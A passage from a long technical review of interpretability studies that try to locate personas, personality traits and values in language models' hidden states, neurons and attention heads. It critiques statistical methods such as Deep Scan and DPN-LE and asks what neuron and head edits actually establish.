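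The error bars probably don't measure how much the results would change with new statements. Cintas and colleagues report averages over five runs with 100 randomly sampled statements per group. For agreeableness in Llama's last layer, the Calinski–Harabasz score is 3,264.5 with a standard deviation of 0.002. Five different samples would almost certainly vary more than that, so the runs probably reused the same statements.

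In Granite, the distance is between 16 and 19 for nine personas but in the thousands or tens of thousands for openness, virtue ethics, utilitarianism, conservatism and liberalism. The most likely cause is a few huge activations, which dominate the main axes of variation unless the dimensions are standardised first. To produce a silhouette score of 0.99, these huge values must occur in almost all the statements of one group and almost none of the other. A difference in the final token could again be responsible, but this is also a guess. Openness accounts for nearly all of Granite's mean distance of about 429 for the five personality traits.

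Other studies of the same Llama model point to the middle layers. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) compared hidden states with and without a personality prompt, for personalities such as "Content" and "Depressed", and found the most prominent differences there. *Beyond Static Personas* found that persona neurons were most concentrated in the middle layers of both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Both studies prompted the model to have a personality, as Poonia and Jain did, so the disagreement may again reflect the task as much as the location. Still, "the final third" is best read as applying to one kind of text in Llama, with partial support from Granite.

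### How Deep Scan works

McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, originally developed the search algorithm behind Deep Scan for problems such as customs inspection. In one of their examples, smugglers hollow out pineapples and fill them with drugs, so a series of shipments from the same country are all a little heavy. No single shipment is suspicious enough to open, but together they are, because they are all unusual in the same way. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, used the idea to detect computer-generated images. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, then applied it to language models to detect false, toxic and stereotyped sentences. In the persona study, sentences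 correspond to shipments and dimensions to attributes like weight.

The first step converts every value into an empirical p-value, which is roughly the share of baseline values that are at least as large. For sentence $m$ and dimension $j$,

$$p_{mj} = \frac{1 + \text{number of baseline values} \ge x_{mj}}{1 + B},$$

where $x_{mj}$ is the value and $B$ is the number of baseline sentences. Suppose an extravert statement has the value 0.75 in some dimension, and 5 of 300 baseline statements have a value at least that large. The p-value is then 6/301, or about 0.02. If the persona made no difference, p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 5 per cent of them would fall below 0.05.

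The second step scores a group of sentences and dimensions by how many small p-values it contains beyond the number expected. McFowland and colleagues describe two scores that do this. The one that Rateike and colleagues mainly use, Higher Criticism, is

$$F(S) = \max_{\alpha} \frac{N_\alpha - N\alpha}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

Here $S$ is the group, $N$ is its number of p-values (sentences times dimensions), and $N_\alpha$ is the number of those below the level $\alpha$. The numerator is the excess over the expected count, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count if the p-values are independent. Rateike and colleagues try ten levels of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and keep the highest score, so the scan can pick up either a few very extreme values or many mildly raised ones. The alternative Berk–Jones score measures the same excess as a likelihood ratio and tends to select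 larger groups.

For example, with 100 persona sentences and $\alpha$ = 0.05, each dimension should have about 5 small p-values by chance. If dimension A has 60, dimension B has 40 and dimension C has 8, then A alone scores (60 − 5)/2.18, or 25.2. A and B together have 100 small p-values, compared with an expected 10, and score 29.2. Adding C lowers the score to 24.6, because C adds 100 p-values but only 3 more small ones than expected. The scan therefore flags A and B.

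The 4,096 dimensions can form $2^{4096}$ possible groups, far too many to try. But for a fixed set of sentences and a fixed $\alpha$, all groups of the same size contain the same number of p-values, so the best group of 50 dimensions, for example, is the 50 with the most small p-values. The search can therefore sort the dimensions by their number of small p-values and score only the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, for 4,096 groups in all.

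The same shortcut finds the best sentences for a fixed set of dimensions. Deep Scan starts from a random selection, then alternates between picking the best sentences for the current dimensions and the best dimensions for those sentences until the score stops rising. The search can stop short of the best overall solution, so it is repeated from several random starts. In McFowland and colleagues' experiments, a search took fewer than three rounds on average, and 50 starts were enough to come close to the best group with high probability.

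### How it differs from a z-score cut-off

Ranking removes the influence of very large values. With 300 baseline statements, the smallest possible p-value is 1/301, which corresponds to a z-score of about 2.7 for normal data. A value three standard deviations above the mean and one thirty above it both receive that minimum. A dimension that is very large in every text gets ordinary p-values because it is equally large in the baseline. The method also needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is why Rateike and colleagues chose it for skewed activations.

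The scan is also much more sensitive to small shifts than a z-score cut-off. Suppose a persona raises a dimension by one standard deviation. If the values are normally distributed, 26 per cent of persona statements will fall in the top 5 per cent of the baseline. With 100 statements, this dimension alone would have a Higher Criticism score of 9.6. Its z-score, measured as an effect size, would be 1, far below a cut-off of 3.

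There is no fixed standard that a dimension has to meet, either. Let $e$ be the average excess of the $k$ dimensions already in the group, meaning the share of small p-values minus $\alpha$. With the sentences and $\alpha$ fixed, the score is proportional to $e\sqrt{k}$. Adding a dimension with excess $x$ raises it if

$$x > e\left(\sqrt{k(k+1)} - k\right),$$

and for a large group the right-hand side is close to $e/2$. A dimension therefore gets in if its excess is more than about half the average of those already there. That is a generous rule. When a persona shifts many dimensions slightly, it admits a large part of the hidden state.

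The scan may be narrower than the z-score rule because it would miss any dimension that a persona lowers. The persona paper defines the p-value by the share of baseline values that exceed the observed one, so its scan looks only for raised values. Rateike and colleagues found that some dimensions shift upwards and others downwards when a text is false, toxic or stereotyped, and they ran separate scans for each direction.

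A search over so many groups will always find one with a high score, even in noise. To correct for this, McFowland and colleagues suggest repeating the entire scan on many samples of baseline data only and comparing the best score from each with the original result. Cintas and colleagues instead check whether the sentences that the scan selects express the persona.

### How well it detects each persona

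They report two figures for this. Precision is the share of selected sentences that express the persona, and recall is the share of persona sentences that the scan selects. The table gives averages over 100 scans of Llama's last layer. The first two columns of figures use the persona's own non-matching statements as the baseline. The last two use the matching statements of the other personas on the same topic, so that the scan has to tell a liberal from a conservative and not just from a non-liberal. (The paper's names for these comparisons differ between its text and its tables, and its results table labels the conservative persona as conscientiousness.)

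| Persona | Precision, own non-matching | Recall, own non-matching | Precision, same topic | Recall, same topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Openness | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Extraversion | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Neuroticism | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
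| Cultural relativism | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Moral nihilism | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Deontology | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Conservative | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Liberal | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Anti-immigration | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Anti-LGBTQ rights | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

When each persona's statements are compared with its own non-matching statements, precision is well above chance for all fourteen personas. Chance is about 0.5 if half the test sentences express the persona. Precision is highest for personality, as expected given its loosely matched baselines. It is lowest for deontology, although the paper's text identifies moral nihilism as the lowest. Deontology also has the highest silhouette score of any persona in this layer, so whatever separates the groups so clearly on the main axes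 of variation cannot be what Deep Scan uses to detect the persona.

Precision drops to between 0.42 and 0.63 for nine of the fourteen personas when the scan has to distinguish them from other personas on the same topic. If these test sets are also evenly split, the scan does no better than guessing for agreeableness, conscientiousness, deontology and conservatism. It distinguishes agreeable statements from rude ones, but not from conscientious ones. Many of the dimensions it flags for agreeableness presumably respond to something that pleasant, well-adjusted statements have in common.

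The exceptions fit this explanation. Neuroticism is the only gloomy trait among the Big Five, moral nihilism is the only ethical position that denies morality, and opposition to LGBTQ rights has its own subject. Tone or topic would be enough to distinguish each of them. Moral nihilism is easier to distinguish from the other ethical positions (0.96) than from its own non-matching statements (0.78), which also discuss whether right and wrong exist.

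These figures also depend on how common the persona is in the test set. Deep Scan looks for patterns across a group of sentences, so it needs a good number of examples. In one layer of OPT, an older model from Meta, Rateike and colleagues achieved a precision of 0.88 when half of the test sentences contained stereotypes, but only 0.10, which is no better than chance, when a tenth did. Anyone monitoring ordinary text for a rare persona should expect precision closer to 0.10, unless the signal is much stronger.

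### How many shared dimensions to expect by chance

Cintas and colleagues then compared the flagged dimensions of different personas. All five ethical positions share 719 dimensions, or 17.6 per cent of the hidden state. The four political personas share 386 (9.4 per cent) and the five personality traits share 312 (7.6 per cent). Each ethical position has 15 to 57 dimensions that no other persona on the same topic shares, compared with 84 to 227 for each political persona and 62 to 209 for each personality trait. They conclude that the dimensions for ethical views are more polysemantic, and that political views occupy more distinct places.

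Large sets overlap even when they have nothing to do with each other, so the first thing to work out is how much overlap to expect. If $k$ sets of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_k$ were independent random selections from 4,096 dimensions, they would all share

$$4096 \times \frac{n_1}{4096} \times \cdots \times \frac{n_k}{4096}$$

dimensions on average. One table in the paper gives the sizes for three traits as 1,167 (agreeableness), 1,210 (conscientiousness) and 1,177 (openness). If all five traits had about 1,180, the expected overlap would be 8 dimensions. The observed 312 is nearly forty times that.

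Another table, however, gives much larger sizes of 2,210, 2,692 and 2,494 for the same three traits, along with 1,721 for extraversion and 2,038 for neuroticism. The precision and recall are identical for the three traits in both tables. Different scans or scoring functions are unlikely to produce identical results, so the two tables probably describe the same scans but count the dimensions differently. For example, one count might include every dimension that any of the 100 scans flagged, and the other only those that most scans flagged. With the larger sizes, chance alone would produce 185 dimensions shared by all five traits.

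| Personality traits | Expected, smaller sizes | Expected, larger sizes | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions shared by all five | 8 | 185 | 312 |
| Dimensions unique to one trait | about 300 each | 53 to 141 each | 62 to 209 each |

The conclusion depends heavily on the sizes chosen. With the smaller sizes, the traits have a large common component and fewer unique dimensions than random sets would. With the larger sizes, the common component is less than twice as large as expected by chance, and the number of unique dimensions is close to chance. The unique dimensions don't show that each trait has its own place in either case, because random sets would have about as many or more.

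For ethics and politics, we can calculate how large the sets would have to be for chance to explain the overlap. Four political sets would share 386 dimensions by chance if each had about 2,270, which is well within the range of the larger personality sets. Five ethical sets would need about 2,890 each to share 719. No personality trait has that many, but a scan with a weak signal tends to return more dimensions. At layer 1, where the scan performed no better than chance on two of three traits and only slightly better on the third, it returned between 2,815 and 3,240. Ethics also has the lowest precision of any topic in the last layer. The greater overlap among ethical positions may therefore reflect larger, noisier sets as much as shared meaning.

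Independent random sets are only a rough baseline, because some dimensions vary together and some probably respond to almost any difference between two groups of texts. It would be better to run the same scan on five contrasts that involve no persona, such as statements about cooking versus statements about gardening, and count the dimensions they share.

### What the shared dimensions could be

If the overlap does exceed chance, the shared dimensions must respond to something that matching statements have in common across very different personas. Positive tone cannot fully explain the overlap among the five personality traits, because a dimension that tracked tone would rise for agreeable, conscientious, open and extraverted statements but fall for neurotic ones, so a scan for raised values would not flag it for all five.

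Sentence form is a better candidate. The non-matching examples in the paper often contain a negation, as in "I don't appreciate ideas" or "I am quiet and don't socialize much". A model asked to write something a persona would reject may well negate what the persona would say. Systematic differences in length or the last word could have the same effect. The warning about wording and syntax in *From Representations to Behaviors* applies here because one process generated all fourteen datasets.

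A more interesting possibility is that the model uses common machinery for different personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* examines whether each persona has its own internal preferences or whether personas share a common representation. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states, to predict which of two tasks Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B would choose. They found a single direction that tracks a model's preferences even as prompts change them. By analogy, some dimensions in Llama might track whether the speaker endorses something. But this wouldn't easily explain the overlap that Cintas and colleagues found, because most of the non-matching statements are also endorsements, of other things.

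When Cintas and colleagues scanned all the statements from one topic against those from the other two, precision was 0.89 for politics and at least 0.98 for ethics and personality. Ethics and personality shared no flagged dimensions, while the overlap was about 7 per cent between ethics and politics and 12 per cent between politics and personality. They take this as evidence that each topic has distinct locations.

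Much of that separation follows from how the comparison works. The baseline for ethics includes all the personality statements, so a dimension is flagged for ethics only if ethical statements rank high among them. The same dimension will then usually rank low for personality. It could be flagged for both only if the political statements were low enough to make up the difference. The method would therefore probably find little overlap even in a model with no separate regions for the three topics. Vocabulary alone may also distinguish the topics, since statements about immigration share few words with statements about missing deadlines.

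### Whether the flagged dimensions are special

High precision does not show that persona information is mainly in the flagged dimensions, because the other dimensions may contain just as much. The simplest test is to draw 1,200 dimensions at random, select sentences by scanning only those, and compare the precision. Cintas and colleagues do not report this comparison.

There is good reason to think that random dimensions would do well. Suppose a persona raises 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions by half a standard deviation each, and all dimensions otherwise vary independently. A random selection of 1,200 would include about 293 of the affected ones. Adding up all 1,200 values, without knowing which ones are affected, would separate the two groups by 4.2 standard deviations and classify about 98 per cent of texts correctly. Real dimensions are correlated, which would lower that figure, but a large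 random sample would still contain plenty of the information if it is spread widely.

The paper compares Deep Scan with three other methods that use all 4,096 dimensions and no persona labels. Two, local outlier factor and isolation forest, select nearly every sentence and so have a precision of about 0.5. The third, k-means, sorts the texts into two clusters by how close they are to each other. Its precision for agreeableness is 0.8333 with a standard deviation of 0.3726, compared with 0.997 for Deep Scan.

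The k-means figures are probably averages over runs that scored either 1 or 0. If five out of every six runs have a precision of 1 and the sixth has a precision of 0, the mean is 0.8333 and the standard deviation is 0.3727. The precision and recall for conscientiousness and openness fit this pattern almost exactly. A precision of 0 means that the cluster counted as "persona" contained no persona statements, so k-means most likely found the right two groups but attached the labels the wrong way round. If this inference from the averages is right, a standard clustering method using the whole hidden state separates the two groups of statements almost perfectly for each of these three traits. Deep Scan's near-perfect precision would then show how different the two groups are, not that its 1,200 dimensions have a special role.

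For the other two traits, Deep Scan reaches a precision of 0.95, while k-means reaches only 0.77 for extraversion and 0.63 for neuroticism. Choosing dimensions seems to help when the persona isn't the most obvious difference between the texts. A supervised classifier, which learns from labelled examples which dimensions to weight, would be a fairer comparison. In the first version of the paper, Cintas and colleagues state that a classifier restricted to the flagged dimensions performs as well as one that uses the full hidden state. None of the paper's tables contains that comparison, and the claim is missing from the version they published in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2025. Even if the claim is correct, it would only show that the flagged dimensions are sufficient for detection, and the dimensions that the scan left out may be sufficient too.

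Both versions also call the flagged dimensions the "minimal subset" that "drives" a persona. Deep Scan doesn't look for a minimal set, but maximises a score that increases when any dimension with about half the average excess is added. The flagged set covers between 28 and 66 per cent of the hidden state, depending on the trait and on which sizes one uses. The conference version acknowledges that a scan of hidden states can't show what drives a persona.

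Cintas and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and leave it to future work to test whether editing the flagged dimensions changes how the model expresses a persona. They also point out that the statements are in English, reflect mainly Western views, focus on US politics and may lack variety. Models can sometimes recognise text that resembles their own output, and the researchers accept that this could undermine their results. Using statements written by people would remove that concern.

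## Personality traits and values in individual neurons, tested by editing

Several groups have run the editing tests that Cintas and colleagues left to future work, though on feed-forward neurons and attention heads instead of hidden-state dimensions. Their edits made models more neurotic, more traditional or less honest, in one case by changing fewer than one neuron in 200. Successful edits are better evidence than a statistical difference alone, but they are weaker evidence of where a trait is represented than they seem, because Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, steered a model just as well by editing components chosen at random.

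### How DPN-LE selects neurons

DPN-LE, developed by Zheng and colleagues, is the closest of these methods to the z-score rule. It compares each neuron's activity between two sets of prompts that ask Llama 3 8B to adopt a personality. Each prompt consists of a description of a person, a question about a dilemma and the word "Response". For openness, the high-trait descriptions describe curious, imaginative people and the low-trait ones describe practical, conventional people. Each trait has 1,000 questions, each paired with a description drawn at random from 80 on either side. The researchers record the neurons' activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer.

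For each neuron $j$, they compute the difference between the two means and the effect size:

$$s_j = \bar{x}_j^{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{low}}, \qquad d_j = \frac{s_j}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{high}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{low}}^2)/2}}$$

A neuron qualifies only if its effect size is above 0.8 or below −0.8 and its raw difference $|s_j|$ is among the largest 0.5 per cent. For example, a neuron that averages 0.9 on high-trait prompts and 0.3 on low-trait ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, has a raw difference of 0.6 and an effect size of 1.2. A neuron that averages 0.03 and 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01, has a larger effect size of 2, but its raw difference of 0.02 is probably too small to qualify.

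To raise the trait, the researchers add a multiple of the raw difference to each selected neuron while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j + \gamma\, s_j$$

They subtract the same amount to lower the trait. At a strength $\gamma$ of 1, each neuron moves by the average gap between the two sets of prompts. They edit only layers 12 to 31, because the high-trait and low-trait prompts form clearly separate clusters from layer 12 onwards. They edit an average of 1,424 neurons per trait.

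### Up to half of a layer shows a "large" effect

By convention, an effect size of 0.8 counts as large. Zheng and colleagues report how many neurons exceed this and two other thresholds for openness, in the first layer that they edit in each model:

| Effect size above | Llama 3 8B, layer 12 | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8,584 (59.9%) | 12,694 (67.0%) |
| 0.8 | 5,799 (40.5%) | 9,491 (50.1%) |
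| 1.0 | 4,363 (30.4%) | 7,284 (38.5%) |

Openness has the highest counts, but those for the other traits are not much lower. On average, 28.9 per cent of the neurons in Llama's layer and 39.8 per cent of those in Qwen's have an effect size above 0.8. The lowest share is 21.4 per cent, for agreeableness in Llama. Flagging every neuron with a large effect would produce thousands of "openness neurons" in a single layer.

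Chance can't explain these numbers. With 1,000 prompts per side, an effect size of 0.8 is about 18 standard errors from zero. The prompts aren't independent, because each description appears in about a dozen of them. But even with only 80 independent prompts per side, one for each description, 0.8 would still be five standard errors from zero.

The differences are real, and they are widespread because each neuron takes a weighted sum of all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state. If the description shifts the hidden state in a single direction, it also shifts every neuron whose weights overlap with that direction, which in practice means nearly all of them. A neuron can therefore have a large effect size merely because its input contains the difference.

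The prompts' fixed format probably inflates the effect sizes too. Every prompt ends the same way, so a neuron's value at the last token should vary less than in ordinary text. The effect size is calculated by dividing by that variation, so less variation makes it larger.

The raw-difference test does nearly all of the narrowing. In Llama, 0.5 per cent of a layer's 14,336 neurons is about 72, and the average number left after both tests is also 72. For the noisiest trait in each model, Zheng and colleagues found that the effect-size test removed only 1 to 4 per cent of the neurons that had passed the raw-difference test. DPN-LE is therefore close to simply selecting the 0.5 per cent of neurons with the largest raw differences.

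That rule favours neurons whose values vary a lot, because the raw difference equals the effect size multiplied by the standard deviation. A neuron with an effect size of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 ranks above one with an effect size of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, even though the second separates the two kinds of prompt much better. The rule makes sense for choosing neurons to edit, since large changes in activity are more likely to affect the output, but it is a poor way to find the neurons most specific to a trait.

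Zheng and colleagues describe the high-trait and low-trait neurons as "mutually exclusive", but this is true by definition, since no neuron can have an effect size both above 0.8 and below −0.8. They also lower the threshold to 0.3 for Qwen because, they say, its differences are generally weaker. In the layers in the table, however, a larger share of neurons passes in Qwen than in Llama at every threshold. Qwen's differences there may be smaller in raw terms, but not relative to the spread.

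### What the edit changed, and at what cost

The main comparison is with NPTI, an earlier method that Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*. They had the model answer questions in character and counted how often each neuron's activation was above zero. A neuron active on 40 per cent of the tokens in extravert replies and 25 per cent of those in introvert replies exceeds their threshold of a 10-percentage-point gap, so they flag it for extraversion. To make the model more extraverted, they boost those neurons and set any positive values of the introvert neurons to zero. Zheng and colleagues count about 43,000 neurons changed per trait, or 9 per cent of the model's neurons.

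GPT-4o rated the edited models' answers from 1 to 10 for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended trait. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, measures how much ability the models lose when edited. Unedited Llama 3 8B solves 75.4 per cent of the problems.

| Llama 3 8B, average of five traits | Trait score | Fluency | GSM8K, trait raised | GSM8K, trait lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
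| Prompt with one adjective | 8.69 | 9.83 | – | – |
| Prompt with a detailed description | 9.35 | 9.90 | – | – |
| NPTI | 9.43 | 9.86 | −16.0 points | −40.8 points |
| DPN-LE, best strength for each trait | 9.11 | 9.08 | – | – |
| DPN-LE, strength 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 | −10.3 points | −5.1 points |

Unedited Qwen scores about 6 for every trait, so the useful part of the scale runs from roughly 6 to 10. By that standard, DPN-LE has a strong effect. On Qwen it scores 8.89, ahead of the two kinds of prompt at 8.44 and 8.19. On Llama, however, a detailed prompt beats DPN-LE on both personality and fluency.

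DPN-LE preserves maths ability much better than NPTI. Lowering openness with NPTI reduces the maths score by 66 points, leaving the model able to solve fewer than one problem in ten, while DPN-LE reduces it by 5. But the maths results come from edits at a strength of 0.8, and the trait score of 9.11 required a greater strength for seven of the ten combinations of trait and direction. The table's last two rows therefore describe different edits, and the effect of the stronger one on maths is unknown. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, DPN-LE loses slightly more than NPTI (6.2 and 8.2 points against 5.1 and 6.5), though a version that gives less weight to neurons with smaller effect sizes loses slightly less.

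Editing neurons to make the model more neurotic lowers its maths score by 18.8 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that neuroticism shares neurons with reasoning. A model that acts anxious may also solve fewer problems regardless of what makes it act that way. The paper doesn't report maths scores for a model prompted to be neurotic, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of neurons they edited. At a strength of 1, editing 0.1 per cent of each layer gave a trait score of 7.55 and a fluency of 9.90, and editing 0.5 per cent gave 8.59 and 9.33. Editing 3 per cent raised the trait score only to 8.68, while fluency dropped to 7.78. They conclude that a small set of highly specific neurons works better than a larger, less specific one. However, editing six times as many neurons at the same strength also makes a much larger change overall,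 and too large a change harms fluency even when only 0.5 per cent are edited. At a strength of 1.5, fluency for that set falls to 5.42. A fair comparison would have reduced the strength as the number of neurons increased.

Zheng and colleagues did not edit a control group of neurons, either random ones or ones that were equally active but unrelated to the trait. Their results show that changing these 1,424 neurons is enough to change the model's personality, but not that changing other neurons would work less well.

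### Neurons for Schwartz's values

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did include a random control in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*. They looked for neurons related to the four broad values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: openness to change (creativity, freedom), self-transcendence (equality, helpfulness), conservation (tradition, security) and self-enhancement (success, wealth). As in the personality studies, the model answered questions while prompted with a description of a person who holds the value or its opposite.

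They summed each neuron's activation over each input and calculated the share of inputs with a positive total. They flagged a neuron if this share differed by more than 3 percentage points between the value and its opposite. In Llama 3.1 8B, they flagged fewer than 0.4 per cent of the 14,336 neurons in a layer (at most 57), mostly around layer 15.

A three-point threshold is low. The dataset has about 3,750 questions for each broad value. For a neuron that is active on half of the inputs, the difference between two independent sets of that size has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so roughly one such neuron in 100 would pass by chance. (Using the same questions on both sides reduces the noise.) Since so few neurons passed, most neurons must be active on nearly all inputs or hardly any, but some of those that passed could have done so by chance. Su and colleagues chose the threshold based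 on its results. With a lower one, they edited more neurons and the values became stronger, but the text got worse.

The edit multiplies the activation of each neuron that favours the value by $1 + \gamma\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference in activity and $\gamma$ is set to 2. It also sets any positive activation of the opposing neurons to zero. For a neuron at the threshold, $\delta$ is 0.03, so its activation increases by 6 per cent. The suppression is far more drastic than the amplification, so it may well account for most of the effect.

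A language model then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the value. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Value | After raising | After lowering | Gap | Gap with neurons from three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 2.21 | 2.47 | 1.80 to 2.07 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.55 to 1.80 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 1.86 | 2.29 | 1.57 to 1.85 |
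| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 2.40 to 2.58 |

The edits move each value by more than half the four-point scale. Su and colleagues didn't test whether the edited models could still reason or get facts right.

The three other methods were designed for different purposes, such as finding neurons that store facts, yet editing the neurons they select produces on average 74 to 82 per cent of the effect (last column of the table). Either the four methods select many of the same neurons, or editing any of several different sets can shift a model's values, in which case no single set is the only location of the value.

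Su and colleagues edited 10 to 50 value neurons and, as a control, the same number of randomly selected ones. The scores rose steadily with the number of value neurons edited but hardly changed with random ones. This is encouraging, but the control may be weaker than it appears, because the amplification depends on $\delta$, which is close to zero for a typical random neuron. If the researchers used each neuron's own $\delta$, they multiplied the random neurons by almost exactly 1, leaving them practically unchanged.

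### Searching attention heads instead

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head reads from the current and earlier tokens and adds its output to the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, trace six personas to three attention heads in a single layer. The personas are evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (a defeatist who expects to fail). For each persona, they took the difference between the average activations with and without a persona prompt, and followed its direction through the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction turned sharply at the attention part of layer 14 and then stayed almost the same to the end. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same turn occurred at layer 20.

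They then scored each head in that layer by how much it contributed to the persona difference. The score is the dot product $v_i \cdot v$, where $v_i$ is the difference that head $i$ adds to the hidden state and $v$ is the sum of these differences over all heads. It is large when a head contributes strongly in the same direction as the total. In Llama, heads 24, 30 and 32 scored highest for all six personas. In Qwen, heads 3, 5 and 28 scored highest, except that for hallucination the researchers steered three different heads in layer 19.

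The researchers tested the heads by ablation as well as steering. With a persona prompt, they set the highest-scoring heads in Qwen's layer 20 to zero, then those in layers 15 and 19. The persona faded quickly, whereas removing random heads had little effect. Coherence and general knowledge held up. The test included more than the three heads in layer 20, so those three are probably not the only ones that matter.

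Steering only these heads also did less damage than steering the whole hidden state. Izawa and colleagues measured how strongly a model could express or suppress a persona while its coherence stayed above 80 out of 100. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons. The researchers scored coherence separately because standard tests did not detect the damage. Under strong steering, the humorous persona's output broke down into strings of "like, like, like", but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely changed. A maths or knowledge benchmark alone is therefore weak evidence that an edit is harmless.

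Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, also searched attention heads but arrived at a much larger set. They trained a separate linear probe on the output of every head to distinguish, for example, honest answers from dishonest ones. The top 15 per cent by accuracy, about 154 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, are the "value heads". The researchers then suppressed them by shrinking their output to a thousandth, and did the same to equal numbers of random heads. A language model judged what share of the answers still had each quality:

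| Llama 3.1 8B | Unedited | Random heads suppressed (average of five draws) | Value heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Suppressing the value heads lowers honesty, helpfulness and coherence far more than suppressing random heads does. Complexity and verbosity show no such difference, and Ma and colleagues conclude that no small group of heads controls them. Suppressing random heads still lowers honesty by 21 points, about a third of the total, so either intervention damages the model substantially.

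That raises the question of whether the value heads are specific to values or just important for producing sensible text. Ma and colleagues tried to rule out the second possibility by measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text without these heads. In all four models and on both collections of text, the results are identical to two decimal places whether the value heads, random heads or no heads are suppressed. It seems implausible that suppressing so many heads has no measurable effect on prediction when it visibly harms the answers. The suppression was probably not active during this test, in which case the question remains open.

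The choice of labels also affects which heads count as value heads. Human raters had scored the coherence of the answers from 0 to 4, and Ma and colleagues treated 4 as coherent and 0 or 1 as incoherent. When they counted only 0 as incoherent, the new ranking of heads correlated only weakly with the original (0.24). Suppressing the original "coherence heads" had lowered coherence from 0.79 to 0.22, but suppressing the new ones raised it slightly, to 0.85.

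### How the components searched determine the answer

These studies offer very different answers to where a persona or value is:

| Search | Components | What the researchers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Scan | Dimensions of the hidden state | 28 to 66% of the last layer |
| NPTI | Feed-forward neurons | About 9% of the model |
| DPN-LE | Feed-forward neurons | 0.5% of layers 12 to 31 |
| Value neurons | Feed-forward neurons | Under 0.4% per layer, mostly near layer 15 |
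| Style modulation heads | Attention heads | Three heads in layer 14 |
| Value heads | Attention heads | 15% of all heads |

Each group found what it was looking for in the kind of component it searched. None of them searched both neurons and heads with the same statistic, so their results can't be used to compare the two. The number of components selected is also weak evidence of how concentrated a trait is, because the researchers often fixed it in advance. DPN-LE would select about 0.5 per cent of neurons even for a trait spread evenly over the whole network, and ranking heads by accuracy always produces a top 15 per cent.

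Izawa and colleagues steered the output of each feed-forward block and found almost no effect on personas, which seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that editing neurons inside those blocks strongly changed personality. The studies tested different traits, but the number of layers changed at once probably matters more. Izawa and colleagues steered one layer at a time, while Zheng and colleagues' method, DPN-LE, changes 20 layers together. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so 20 small changes in a similar direction can add up to a large one.

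The findings are more consistent on depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the style modulation heads are in layer 14 and most of the value neurons are near layer 15, and the heads for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness also tend to be in the middle layers. These results would fit a simple account in which heads in the middle of the network write persona information into the hidden state and neurons from there onwards respond to it. The neurons that Su and colleagues found and the heads that Izawa and colleagues found could then be two stages of the same process. No one has tested this, for instance by removing the three heads and checking whether the value neurons still respond.

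Even the concentration in one layer may be limited to smaller models. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

### What a successful edit establishes

If changing a component changes a trait, that component can influence the trait. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes three possibilities that this kind of test alone does not rule out: the edit might work no better where the evidence for localisation is stronger, editing elsewhere in the model might produce the same change, and another location might be better for the edit.

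Wang and Veitch tested this on truthfulness, using a seven-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. They repeated a well-known experiment that had used probes to select 16 heads and made the model more truthful by adding to each one the average difference in its activations between true and false answers. They compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads worked clearly better, with a p-value of about 0.00000002. Most researchers would have taken that as strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

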